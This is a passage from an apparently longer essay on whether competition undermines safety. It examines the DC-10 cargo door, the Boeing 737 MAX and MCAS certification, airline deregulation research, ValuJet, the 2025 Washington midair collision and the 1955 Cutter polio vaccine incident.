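Staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, drafted an airworthiness directive, an order that would have required every airline to fix the door. Their chief, John Shaffer, instead agreed by telephone with the head of McDonnell Douglas's airliner division that the company would handle the repairs through service bulletins, which are only recommendations. Airlines still choosing between the DC-10 and the TriStar would have learned from a directive that the DC-10 had a dangerous fault. Federal accident investigators soon recommended a lock that could not close on a loose latch and vents to relieve the pressure on the floor, but the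 FAA required neither.

Two weeks after the Windsor near miss, engineer Dan Applegate wrote a memo to his superiors at Convair, the subcontractor that built the DC-10's fuselage. He thought cargo doors would inevitably come open again within twenty years, and expected that this would usually destroy the aircraft. Convair's managers did not pass the warning on to McDonnell Douglas, partly because Convair might have had to pay for the changes.

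On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Paris for London. Its rear cargo door blew off within minutes, the floor collapsed, and the pilots lost control. All 346 people on board died. The factory had recorded that workers strengthened the door's locking mechanism before delivery, but they had not. A binding order might not have saved this aircraft, because its paperwork already looked correct. The lock and the vents that the investigators had asked for would have given it a much better chance.

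The FAA then made the door repairs compulsory, and in 1975 it ordered makers of all wide-bodied airliners to protect the cabin floors against a sudden loss of pressure. The second order applied to the TriStar and Boeing's 747 as well as the DC-10, so competitors had to meet the same minimum standard. The earlier decision to rely on bulletins was a gamble, because everyone involved had just seen how dangerous a door failure could be. The race with Lockheed gave McDonnell Douglas a reason to keep the problem quiet, but it does not explain why the FAA went along.

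### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, which left Boeing and the European company Airbus with nearly the whole market for large airliners. Their best-selling models, the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320, competed for the same short and medium routes. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version with new engines that were expected to cut fuel use by up to 15%.

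Boeing was not worried at first. In January 2011 the head of its airliner business, James Albaugh, told employees that Boeing would probably build a new small aircraft by the end of the decade rather than put new engines on the 737. That spring the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, called Boeing's chief executive to say that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. In July American ordered 260 from Airbus, half of them A320neos, and committed to buying 100 737s with new engines, which Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing launched the new model, the 737 MAX, in August.

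The fullest account of what followed is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation that gathered about 600,000 pages of records. The report cites an industry analyst's estimate that developing a new aircraft would have cost about $10 billion, compared with $3 billion for putting new engines on the 737. Modifying the 737 would also have been quicker, and Boeing feared losing more customers while it designed a replacement.

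An old design also appealed to airlines with hundreds of 737s, which wanted their pilots to fly the MAX without simulator training. That training is expensive and takes pilots away from work. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and almost $400 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's later estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the discount would have taken 7 or 8% of its profit on each of Southwest's planes.

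Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design objective, which affected what went into the cockpit. In 2013 an engineer proposed a system, already used on Boeing's 787, that calculates airspeed independently so that pilots can spot a faulty reading. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. Boeing also persuaded the FAA that it would be impractical to install a modern system that ranks cockpit warnings by urgency, although such systems had been common on new airliners since 1982. In an internal presentation, Boeing staff had asked the finance department for help with "how to structure our cost story".

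The FAA provisionally agreed in August 2016 that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX after a computer course, which it expected to take about two hours. When some foreign airlines asked about simulator training, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, argued against it and talked at least one of them out of it. Press reports later identified that airline as Lion Air, of Indonesia.

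### How a small correction became a powerful one

The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher. When the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already large, this placement tended to push the nose up further. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

In one of the test manoeuvres required for certification, pilots also felt less resistance than they should have when pulling back on the controls. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings. When those did not solve the problem, it turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots.

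The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed, and only when both the angle of attack and the turning force were large. It could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. But test flights showed that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a stronger version. Slow flight does not produce the same turning force, so the engineers removed that condition. The stabiliser also has less effect at low speed, so they let MCAS move it by up to 2.5 degrees, about half of its nose-down range. If the angle-of-attack reading stayed high, MCAS could do this repeatedly.

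Each MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on either side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. After the redesign, a single false reading was enough to push the aircraft repeatedly into a dive. An earlier system of the same name, which Boeing had built for a military tanker, compared two sensors.

The engineers accepted a single sensor mainly because they expected pilots to deal with a failure. The controls would seem to be moving the nose by themselves, and pilots already had a procedure for cutting power to the stabiliser's motor when that happened. FAA guidance was based on pilots reacting within four seconds. But in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". This finding appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. After the 2016 redesign, Boeing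 did not reanalyse what would happen if the system failed.

Several people came close to finding the fault. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, another engineer asked whether its repeated activation was a safety problem. A colleague replied that he did not think so, except that a pilot might fight the system and leave the aircraft badly out of balance, which is close to what happened in both crashes. Michael Teal, the programme's chief engineer, told the committee that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could act repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly. He said he had relied on his engineers, though none of them formally reported to him.

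### What the FAA and the pilots did not know

Boeing mentioned MCAS to the FAA as early as 2012. But in 2013 a group of employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring closer regulatory scrutiny and more pilot training. They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system that adjusted the stabiliser. In March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful version, Forkner asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash, and most pilots did not know MCAS existed.

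Boeing denied hiding anything. In a letter to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it said it had told regulators and customers about MCAS many times, by name, and had described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing had provided such information, but found it hard to know whether the omissions were deliberate or just bad judgement. It also could not establish that the redesign and Forkner's request were coordinated. An international panel of regulators concluded that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS in fragments, to separate groups, so nobody there could easily see what the whole system did.

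Boeing also kept quiet about a broken cockpit warning for more than a year. The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that the warning did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft, because the software enabled it only on those with an optional display. Boeing planned to fix this in 2020 and told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash. The FAA did not consider the warning essential for safety, but according to the manual, pilots had it.

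### Delegated certification

A Boeing employee acting on behalf of the FAA had approved the 2013 plan to play down MCAS. Under this arrangement, called delegated certification, a regulator lets a manufacturer's employees carry out part of the official safety approval. The FAA has relied on it for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries use it too. The FAA delegates because its staff is small and the people who know a new aircraft best usually work for the company that designed it.

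A reform in 2005 gave manufacturers more of the certification work. It was meant to let the FAA concentrate on new and risky features while companies approved familiar ones. For the MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91.

The employees who did this work depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Four of the employees knew about the test pilot's ten-second reaction. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that any of them did.

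Yet delegation did give the work to people who knew the aircraft well. In 2016, more than two years before the first crash, one of these employees raised the danger of false sensor readings and repeated activation with colleagues at Boeing. They dismissed the concern and it never left the company, much as Applegate's memo had stopped at Convair. An FAA engineer who knew the 737 less well might never have thought of the question, but a Boeing employee who thought of it had no duty to take it to the regulator.

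Giving the FAA more of the work would not have helped if its managers ignored their staff. For example, FAA specialists objected that debris from a failing engine might cut the MAX's rudder cable, but their managers sided with Boeing. In a 2020 draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 43% thought the FAA delegated too much. Barkett and colleagues argue that decades of successful cooperation had led the FAA to trust Boeing instead of checking its work.

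It is less clear that the FAA should have treated the MAX as a new aircraft. Boeing had it certified as an amendment to the 737's 1967 approval, which let it keep some features that would not have met current rules. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation consulted a range of experts and reported that all of them thought a completely new approval would not have made the aircraft safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect". The panel of international regulators found that the FAA had followed its procedure for modified aircraft, but that the procedure covered changes one at a time and could miss their combined effect on the crew.

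### The first crash and the second

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX took off from Bali with a faulty sensor that a mechanic had just installed. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the pilots struggled for control until a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told them to cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta, but the captain did not record what had solved the problem. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

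Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions within ten days but did not name MCAS. The FAA had named it in a draft and then deleted the reference. Boeing explained the system to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked about it.

In December the FAA estimated that if nobody fixed MCAS, the MAX might have 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. This was less reckless than the total suggests, because the estimate covered thousands of aircraft over several decades. If 4,800 aircraft each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 years of service by one aircraft. About 300 were in use that winter, so by this reckoning the chance of another crash in the next four and a half months was only a little over 1%.

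The second crash happened on 10 March 2019, when a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and all 157 people on board died. The two crashes killed 346 people, the same number as the 1974 Paris crash. Two crashes within two years of the first passenger flight suggest that the true risk was many times higher than the FAA had estimated. Pilots evidently handled MCAS much worse than Boeing and the FAA had assumed, and Boeing had not told the FAA about the test that might have corrected this assumption.

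By February 2019, the FAA had drafted an internal review of MCAS. The draft questioned some assumptions about pilots but found that Boeing had complied with every regulation. In December 2019, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee he was not familiar with the details of the estimate of 15 crashes.

### Grounding, a new law and a missing set of bolts

China grounded the MAX within a day of the second crash, and Europe and Canada followed. The FAA grounded it from 13 March until November 2020. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, stay off if they disagree and act only once each time the angle becomes too large. After trying for eight years to avoid a simulator training requirement, Boeing recommended in January 2020 that every MAX pilot train in a simulator.

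In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA can still delegate approvals to company employees, but it has to approve each of these employees, and companies can be penalized for pressuring them. Before it delegates the approval of a new critical feature, the FAA also has to check the company's assumptions about how pilots will behave. The law required modern warning systems on airliners certified after December 2022, but Congress waived that deadline for two more versions of the MAX. In return, Boeing had to add other safety improvements to the whole MAX fleet.

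The new law dealt mainly with design, but the next accident resulted from a manufacturing error. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX at about 16,000 feet. Workers at the factory had removed the plug so that others could repair some rivets, then put it back without its four bolts and left no record of the removal. Nobody died, but the seats beside the hole happened to be empty.

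In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at Boeing's factory, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that haste was causing mistakes and that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. When they met, Pierson suggested pausing production, as the military would. He testified that the programme head replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization."

After the door plug blew out, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAXs a month. The limit addressed production pressure unusually directly, because Boeing could no longer gain extra sales by hurrying. But it applied only to Boeing, so Airbus could keep raising output. In October 2025, after inspecting Boeing's factories, the FAA raised the limit to 42. The FAA had also just begun letting Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates for individual aircraft again, a job the agency had taken back for the MAX in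 2019.

The criminal case against Boeing lasted nearly five years. In January 2021 prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to defraud the FAA about MCAS, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if it paid about $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. Most of the money was compensation for airlines. The fine was $244 million, roughly what Boeing would have owed Southwest if pilots had needed simulator training. A jury acquitted Forkner, the only person charged, in 2022. The door plug blew out two days before the three years ended, and the Justice Department later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. Prosecutors negotiated another without a guilty plea, and in November 2025 the same judge dismissed the case at their request. He said the new agreement did not secure the accountability that safety required,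 but that he had no power to refuse the request.

### Did competition cause the MAX crashes?

Competition led Boeing to build the MAX. A few months before American's order, Boeing was planning a new aircraft, which could have had longer landing gear and no need for MCAS. Competing with Airbus also made it valuable to promise cheap training, and that promise gave employees a reason to make MCAS sound unimportant.

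Some critics put more blame on Boeing's managers. Harry Stonecipher, Boeing's president after its merger with McDonnell Douglas, said he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". The economist William Lazonick calculated that between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares and $17.4 billion on dividends. The total is six times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft, so Boeing could have afforded to test the MAX properly despite the competition. Boeing also had safety problems with the 787, which it had designed years before the A320neo appeared. Regulators grounded the 787 in 2013 after two battery fires, and investigators found that Boeing had not considered the worst effects of a fire and that the FAA had missed the omission.

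Flawed engineering was the most direct cause of the crashes, and some of the flaws had little to do with haste. For example, the assumption that pilots would react in four seconds came from general guidance. American accident investigators later concluded that better methods for testing such assumptions probably existed, but that manufacturers did not commonly use them and the rules did not require them. The FAA's weak oversight left the errors uncorrected but did not cause them.

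Boeing also probably did not knowingly risk lives to save money. By January 2020 it estimated that the crashes would cost nearly $19 billion, almost fifty times the most it could have owed Southwest. A company that understood the risk would have had a strong financial reason to connect the second sensor. Liability deters only managers who know the risk, and Boeing's organisation kept that knowledge from people like Teal. Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks, but the records suggest that different people each knew part of the problem. The case also fits the normalization of deviance less well than the Challenger disaster does, because MCAS had no record of smaller failures for people to get used to before the Lion Air flights.

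Airbus is the natural comparison, since it sold to the same airlines and also put new engines on an old design. The A320neo has had no similar crashes. But Airbus had an easier task, because the A320 stands higher off the ground and already had computerised flight controls. Airbus was also ahead, and Boeing was trying to catch up. Its success shows that competition in this market did not make a disaster inevitable, but it does not show that Airbus would have behaved better in Boeing's position.

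The repaired MAX is better evidence that Boeing had a choice. It uses the same airframe and engines, but its software now reads both sensors and its pilots train in simulators. Airlines still order it in large numbers.

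## How airlines compete without competing on safety

Airlines compete hard, but rarely on safety. Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled American airlines' fares and routes, so they competed mainly on service. Congress then let them choose their own fares and routes, in a change phased in by 1983. New airlines entered the market and average fares fell, but the FAA's safety rules stayed in force. Deregulation is therefore a fairly good test of how price competition affects safety when safety rules do not change.

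### Accident rates after 1978

Flying became safer after deregulation. The economist Nancy Rose reports in *Fear of Flying?* (1991), a review of the research, that large American airlines had 54% fewer accidents per million flights in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. A passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from one in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to one in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71%, which is evidence against the idea that airlines were skimping on maintenance.

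But accident rates had already been falling for decades, and they might have fallen faster without deregulation. Rose extended the 1955–77 trend and found that later accident rates stayed close to it. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, extended the 1960–78 trend instead, and calculated that the accident rate levelled off after 1978 and was well above the trend by 1996. His starting point probably explains some of the difference, because jets and better air traffic control made safety improve unusually fast in the 1960s. Savage thinks the rate levelled off mainly because no comparable technical advance followed, and calls it a stretch to blame deregulation for that. He estimates that deregulation adds 9 to 12 deaths a year in the air but prevents 200 to 300 on the roads, because some people fly instead of driving.

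The new airlines were the main worry. Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, calculated that passengers on new airlines were twelve times as likely to die on a flight as passengers on the big established airlines. But only three of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths, in one accident each, so that figure depends on very few crashes. Most studies of all accidents, fatal or not, found the new airlines no worse. However, the airlines that started in the early 1990s had a worse safety record than the established ones.

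### Do struggling airlines have more accidents?

If competition harms safety by reducing profits, less profitable airlines should have more accidents. Rose tested this in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), using data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin in the previous year (the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax). A crash can lower profits in the year it happens, so using the previous year's margin avoided mistaking that effect for a cause. She also allowed for the length of flights, the airline's experience, the share of its flights that were international, and the harsh conditions in Alaska.

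An airline whose profit margin was 7.6 percentage points higher than another's, a typical difference in Rose's data, could expect about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. This effect could just about have been due to chance, but it became larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in better and worse years. That makes it less likely that the link exists only because good managers produce both high profits and safe flights.

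The effect seemed strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample. Rose estimated that the same rise in margin would cut their accidents by roughly 15 to 20%, but she found no clear effect for the largest airlines. Accidents were too rare to be sure that size mattered, but the difference was much clearer in reports of less serious incidents. Large airlines may have less need to cut safety when money is short because they can borrow more easily, and less freedom to do so because the FAA watches them more closely.

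Other studies have had mixed results. A 1986 study of 11 large airlines in the 1960s found no significant relationship, though with so few airlines it could easily have missed one. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* describes two later studies. One, of American airlines from 1980 to 2002, closely matched Rose's results. The other, of 120 Canadian airlines, found that smaller ones with higher margins had more accidents, although those that spent more on maintenance had fewer. According to BYU, where Peter Madsen works, his study of 133 American airlines found them safest when their profits were either far above or far below target. That would make sense if managers are most tempted to trim costs when a target is just within reach.

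The evidence suggests that lack of money can harm safety at small airlines, but it gives little reason to think that competition made the large ones dangerous. Rose did not take her results as an argument against deregulation, because such an argument would also require showing how much deregulation had reduced profits.

### ValuJet

ValuJet was a small airline that grew too fast for its managers and the FAA to keep up. It began flying from Atlanta in October 1993, offering basic service without full meals, and grew from two aircraft to 52 by May 1996. A senior manager who joined in 1994 told investigators that he found "lots of sloppiness due to rapid growth", according to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997).

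ValuJet left its heavy maintenance to contractors. At one contractor, SabreTech in Miami, 587 people worked on three ValuJet jets in early 1996, three-quarters of them temporary workers from other companies. The workers removed old oxygen generators, canisters that supply passengers' emergency masks through a chemical reaction that gives off intense heat. Mechanics signed forms saying the generators had safety caps, but the caps were missing. On 11 May SabreTech sent the generators to Atlanta in the hold of ValuJet Flight 592. At least one went off and started a fire, and the aircraft crashed into the Everglades about ten minutes after take-off. All 110 people on board died.

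FAA inspectors carried out 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of ValuJet in less than three years, but the inspector responsible for the airline's maintenance never completed an inspection of SabreTech. He went there once, in January 1996, and left after a few hours to deal with another problem. The head of the FAA's Atlanta office had asked for more inspectors, but his superiors refused because, according to a staffing formula, the office might already have too many. The formula didn't account for how quickly ValuJet was growing. Another inspector testified that he had no right to ask ValuJet to slow down while it was doing everything the rules required.

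In a February 1996 report, staff at FAA headquarters recommended considering whether ValuJet should have to requalify for its licence. Neither ValuJet nor the FAA's Atlanta office saw the report until after the crash, although a headquarters employee had passed on its main concerns. Later in February, the Atlanta office stopped the airline's growth. The NTSB concluded that by then ValuJet had outgrown its ability to supervise its maintenance.

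Three days after the crash, FAA head David Hinson told a Senate committee that there was "no grey area" between safe and unsafe airlines, FlightGlobal reported. But in June ValuJet agreed to stop flying, and Hinson conceded that the FAA had reacted too slowly, according to Aerossurance's *ValuJet Flight 592*. The airline returned in September with far fewer aircraft.

ValuJet's expansion is the closest this history comes to a race, and it clearly strained the airline. But the crash also exposed a gap in the minimum safety rules that applied to all airlines. The FAA knew of five earlier fires involving oxygen generators, the first in 1986, yet it did not require smoke detectors or extinguishers in holds like the one on Flight 592, so even rich, well-run airlines could fly without them. The Los Angeles Times (1997) quoted the NTSB's conclusion that the crash would probably not have happened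 if the FAA had followed the board's 1988 advice on fire protection in these holds.

### Learning from crashes and near misses

Airlines and the government have built a shared system for finding dangers, and its oldest part is the independent investigation of crashes. The NTSB determines the probable cause of each accident and publishes its findings. The FAA runs air traffic control and licenses airlines, so the NTSB can criticise how those jobs are done without criticising itself. For example, it named the FAA's failure to require fire protection as one of the causes of the ValuJet crash. But the NTSB can only recommend changes, and the FAA can decline to make them.

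An investigation also begins only after something has gone badly wrong. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly hit the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but not pilots at other airlines, much as the warning from the Davis-Besse reactor never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

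The FAA asked pilots to report their mistakes, but many did not want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA has run the reporting scheme instead. NASA cannot punish pilots, and its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they learn. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days, which gives pilots a reason to report a mistake that a controller may have noticed. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

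Voluntary reports can reveal a problem but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many people kept quiet. Data from flight recorders can help measure how common it is. Higgins explains in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that airlines once used the recorders only after crashes but now analyse data from ordinary flights. If many aircraft are approaching a particular runway too fast, for example, analysts can find out before one of them crashes. Airlines also pool this data through MITRE, a non-profit that combines the records so that an airline can compare itself with the industry without seeing a rival's results.

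The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), founded in 1997, decides what to do about many of these dangers. Its members include airline associations, aircraft and engine makers, pilots' unions, NASA and the FAA. They look for the most important risks and agree on remedies, which airlines adopt voluntarily. CAST set out to cut the fatal accident rate in American commercial aviation by 80% by 2007. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

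The team cannot take all the credit, since the FAA also mentions new aircraft and new regulations. Fatal crashes are so rare that one or two bad years can change such a percentage considerably, and the team began work just after an unusual run of five deadly crashes between 1994 and 1996. Still, several once-common kinds of accident that the team had concentrated on, such as flying a working aircraft into the ground, had almost disappeared among American airlines.

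### Why rivals share what they know

In theory, airlines could make more money by offering different levels of safety, with safer airlines charging more, because they would then compete less on price. Savage argues that this rarely happens because passengers cannot tell which of the major airlines is safer. Crashes are too rare to rank airlines reliably, and their causes are often unusual. An airline that spent more on safety than its rivals would have trouble persuading passengers to pay for it.

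Advertising safety would not help an airline much either, because it would remind people of crashes. In a 1978 study of 30 common risks, people dreaded commercial flying more than any other, including handguns and motorcycles. A crash at one airline can therefore frighten customers away from all of them, just as an accident at one nuclear reactor can hurt the owners of the others. In Taiwan, an airline that had a crash lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months, and its rivals temporarily lost about 5% of theirs.

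Airlines also lose little competitive advantage by sharing safety information. Competing airlines fly the same models of aircraft into the same airports, under the same air traffic controllers, so a danger that one crew discovers probably threatens the others too. An airline can warn its competitors about a confusing approach to a runway without revealing anything about its fares or plans for new routes.

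But shared interests do not stop one airline from cutting corners, because the savings come at once and a crash may not happen for years. Investors also react fairly mildly to crashes. In research that Rose reviewed, an airline lost on average about 1.5% of its market value in the two days after a fatal accident. Airlines therefore still need binding rules, and the history of small commuter airlines suggests that such rules work. In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules for these airlines on pilots, training, maintenance and equipment, and their rate of passenger deaths then fell by more than half. Savage attributes most of the improvement to larger aircraft with better engines, so the rules probably explain only part of it.

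### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided with an Army helicopter half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, where the jet was about to land. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. KTVZ called it the deadliest commercial aviation accident in the United States in more than 20 years.

The danger was already visible in existing records. In March 2025 the NTSB reported 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Many of these encounters were probably harmless, since aircraft near a busy airport often fly close together. But in 85 of them the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically, or about two serious near misses a month.

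The NTSB settled its final findings in January 2026. Its report, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, puts much of the blame on the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to the path of landing aircraft. The FAA had not regularly reviewed the route or the available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. To keep traffic moving, controllers relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. On the night of the collision, one controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, and the helicopter was flying above the maximum altitude for its route. The Army had not made sure that its pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

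The system that worked well for airlines had two weaknesses here. First, the Army was only partly included. The NTSB recommended that the Army start monitoring flight data from its helicopters and find out what kept its pilots from using safety reporting systems. The NTSB also found that the FAA, aircraft operators and other organisations had not shared and analysed data effectively. Second, the FAA failed to act on risks it knew about. "For years, no one listened," said Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair. More reports would not have solved that problem, because FAA managers already knew of some of the risks but did not make the changes that their own safety procedures should have led to.

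Competition may also have contributed, through schedules rather than safety budgets. Passengers can easily compare departure times, so airlines compete on them. The NTSB found that airlines' scheduling practices and an unsustainable rate of arrivals at this airport had regularly strained the control tower's staff and made flying less safe over time. The board recommended limiting the number of flights in each half hour across all airlines.

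The NTSB also asked the FAA to define a dangerously close encounter and to publish a database of them, so that people outside the agency could see where they happen. The board cannot make the FAA do either, just as it could not make the agency act on the fire protection recommendation it issued eight years before the ValuJet crash.

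## Polio vaccine in 1955 and Covid-19 vaccines in 2020

On 12 April 1955 scientists at the University of Michigan announced that Jonas Salk's vaccine prevented polio. Within hours the American government licensed six companies to make it. Some of the vaccine from one of those companies, Cutter Laboratories of Berkeley, California, contained live virus, and two weeks later doctors were reporting polio in children who had received it.

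The Cutter case, like the Challenger disaster, is better evidence about production pressure than about races. Americans wanted the vaccine before the summer, when polio spread fastest. In 1952, the country's worst year, the disease had paralysed 21,000 people and killed 3,145. The companies had less reason to race one another, because the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a charity that had paid for Salk's research, had promised to buy their output. In August 1954, eight months before the trial results, it ordered up to 27 million doses from five companies to keep them in production.

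### What changed after the trial

Salk used killed virus in his vaccine to simplify testing and reach the public sooner, according to *Polio Vaccine* (2026), a history by the American Association of Immunologists. The 1954 field trial was still very large, with about 420,000 children receiving the vaccine and 200,000 a placebo.

The 1954 trial was also careful. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) explains that the maker's laboratory, Salk's laboratory and the government's Laboratory of Biologics Control each had to test every batch for live virus. In March 1954 two of the first six batches failed the government's tests and two more failed the makers' tests, so the organisers put off the trial for four weeks.

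Much of this care ended with the trial. The organisers had used vaccine only from the two largest producers, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly, to keep the product uniform, so the trial had not tested Cutter's vaccine. The makers then removed a preservative that was weakening the vaccine, and officials accepted data from 6,000 children as evidence that the new version was safe. In April 1955 the government laboratory released most batches after reading the makers' records. It had finished its own cell-culture tests on about half of them and its monkey tests on only six.

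### How live virus survived

The makers grew the virus in monkey kidney cells and killed it with formaldehyde. Too much treatment would spoil the vaccine, so they had to know when to stop. Salk believed that formaldehyde killed the same fraction of the remaining virus each day. If that fraction were 90%, for example, a billion live particles would fall to one after nine days, and after three more days the chance that any survived would be about one in a thousand. On this theory, the treatment itself made the vaccine safe. Before the trial, the Foundation's advisers said that the risk was now at a point "below which it cannot be measured by practicable laboratory procedure".

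But the rate stays steady only if the formaldehyde can reach every particle. Offit (2005), in *Companies, Courts, and the Cutter Case*, writes that poor filtering left bits of dead cells in the vaccine, and these shielded some of the virus. Salk worked this out soon after the outbreak. Treanor (2006), in *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Offit's book, mentions a seemingly trivial change to glass filters and adds that one of the three virus strains in the vaccine was extremely virulent. In 1955, *Time* reported that government investigators had ruled out contamination after manufacture but could not find exactly why the treatment had failed.

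The safety tests used small samples, and the monkey test was less sensitive than the cell cultures. If one dose in a thousand contains live virus, a laboratory that tests 100 doses' worth of vaccine will pass the batch about nine times out of ten. A passed batch of 100,000 doses would then give live virus to about 100 children.

### Failures that nobody added up

Between August and November 1954, Bernice Eddy, a scientist at the government laboratory, tested six samples of Cutter's vaccine, and three of them paralysed monkeys. "There's going to be a disaster," she told a friend. The Washington Post's *The tainted polio vaccine that sickened and fatally paralyzed children in 1955* (2020), which relies largely on Offit's book, says that she reported this to the head of the laboratory, William Workman, and that he never told the committee that recommended the licences. Her tests showed that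 Cutter's process could fail, but not that the batches submitted for sale were bad, because the makers began submitting those only in January 1955.

The makers also often found live virus in their own tests after the treatment should have killed it, and they threw those batches away. The government never learned how many, because it asked only for the records of batches that a company wanted to sell. In June 1955 the Surgeon General, Leonard Scheele, complained that the companies had reported only their good batches, according to *Production of Vaccine* (1955), an article in the New Zealand newspaper the Press.

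The number of batches a maker discards is important evidence of how safe the rest are. Suppose the final test catches 90% of bad batches. If a maker's process produces a bad batch one time in a hundred, about one in a thousand of the batches that pass will be bad. If it produces one a third of the time, nearly one in twenty will be. The test records for the batches on sale look the same in both cases. NASA's managers made a similar error before the Challenger launch by studying only the flights with damaged O-rings.

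Workman knew about the monkeys, so his silence looks more like a gamble than a mistake, although the sources do not explain why he kept quiet. The licensing committee made a mistake that it could have avoided by asking how often the process failed.

### From six cases to a national halt

By 26 April the Public Health Service knew of six polio cases among children who had received Cutter's vaccine. The next day it asked the company to recall the vaccine, and Cutter notified its distributors within an hour. On 28 April the Service set up a national unit to track cases, with help from state health departments and virus laboratories.

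The pattern of cases soon left little doubt about the cause. Paralysis began in the injected limb in 43 of the 55 Cutter patients with full records, a proportion close to that in monkeys injected with live virus. Among patients who had received Eli Lilly's vaccine, paralysis began there in one in ten. About 17 in every 100,000 people who received Cutter's vaccine developed polio within a month, compared with fewer than one in 100,000 who received vaccine from the other four makers.

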